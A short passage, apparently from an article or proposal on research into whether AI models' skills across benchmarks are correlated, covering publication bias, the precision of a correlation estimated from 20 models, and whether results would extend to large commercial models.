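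The researchers should also commit to publishing whatever they find. Burnham suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make separate skills look more common than they are. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have an approximate 95% range of 0.55 to 0.92, which is imprecise but enough to rule out a correlation near zero. The results might not hold for the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data or let outsiders retrain them freely.
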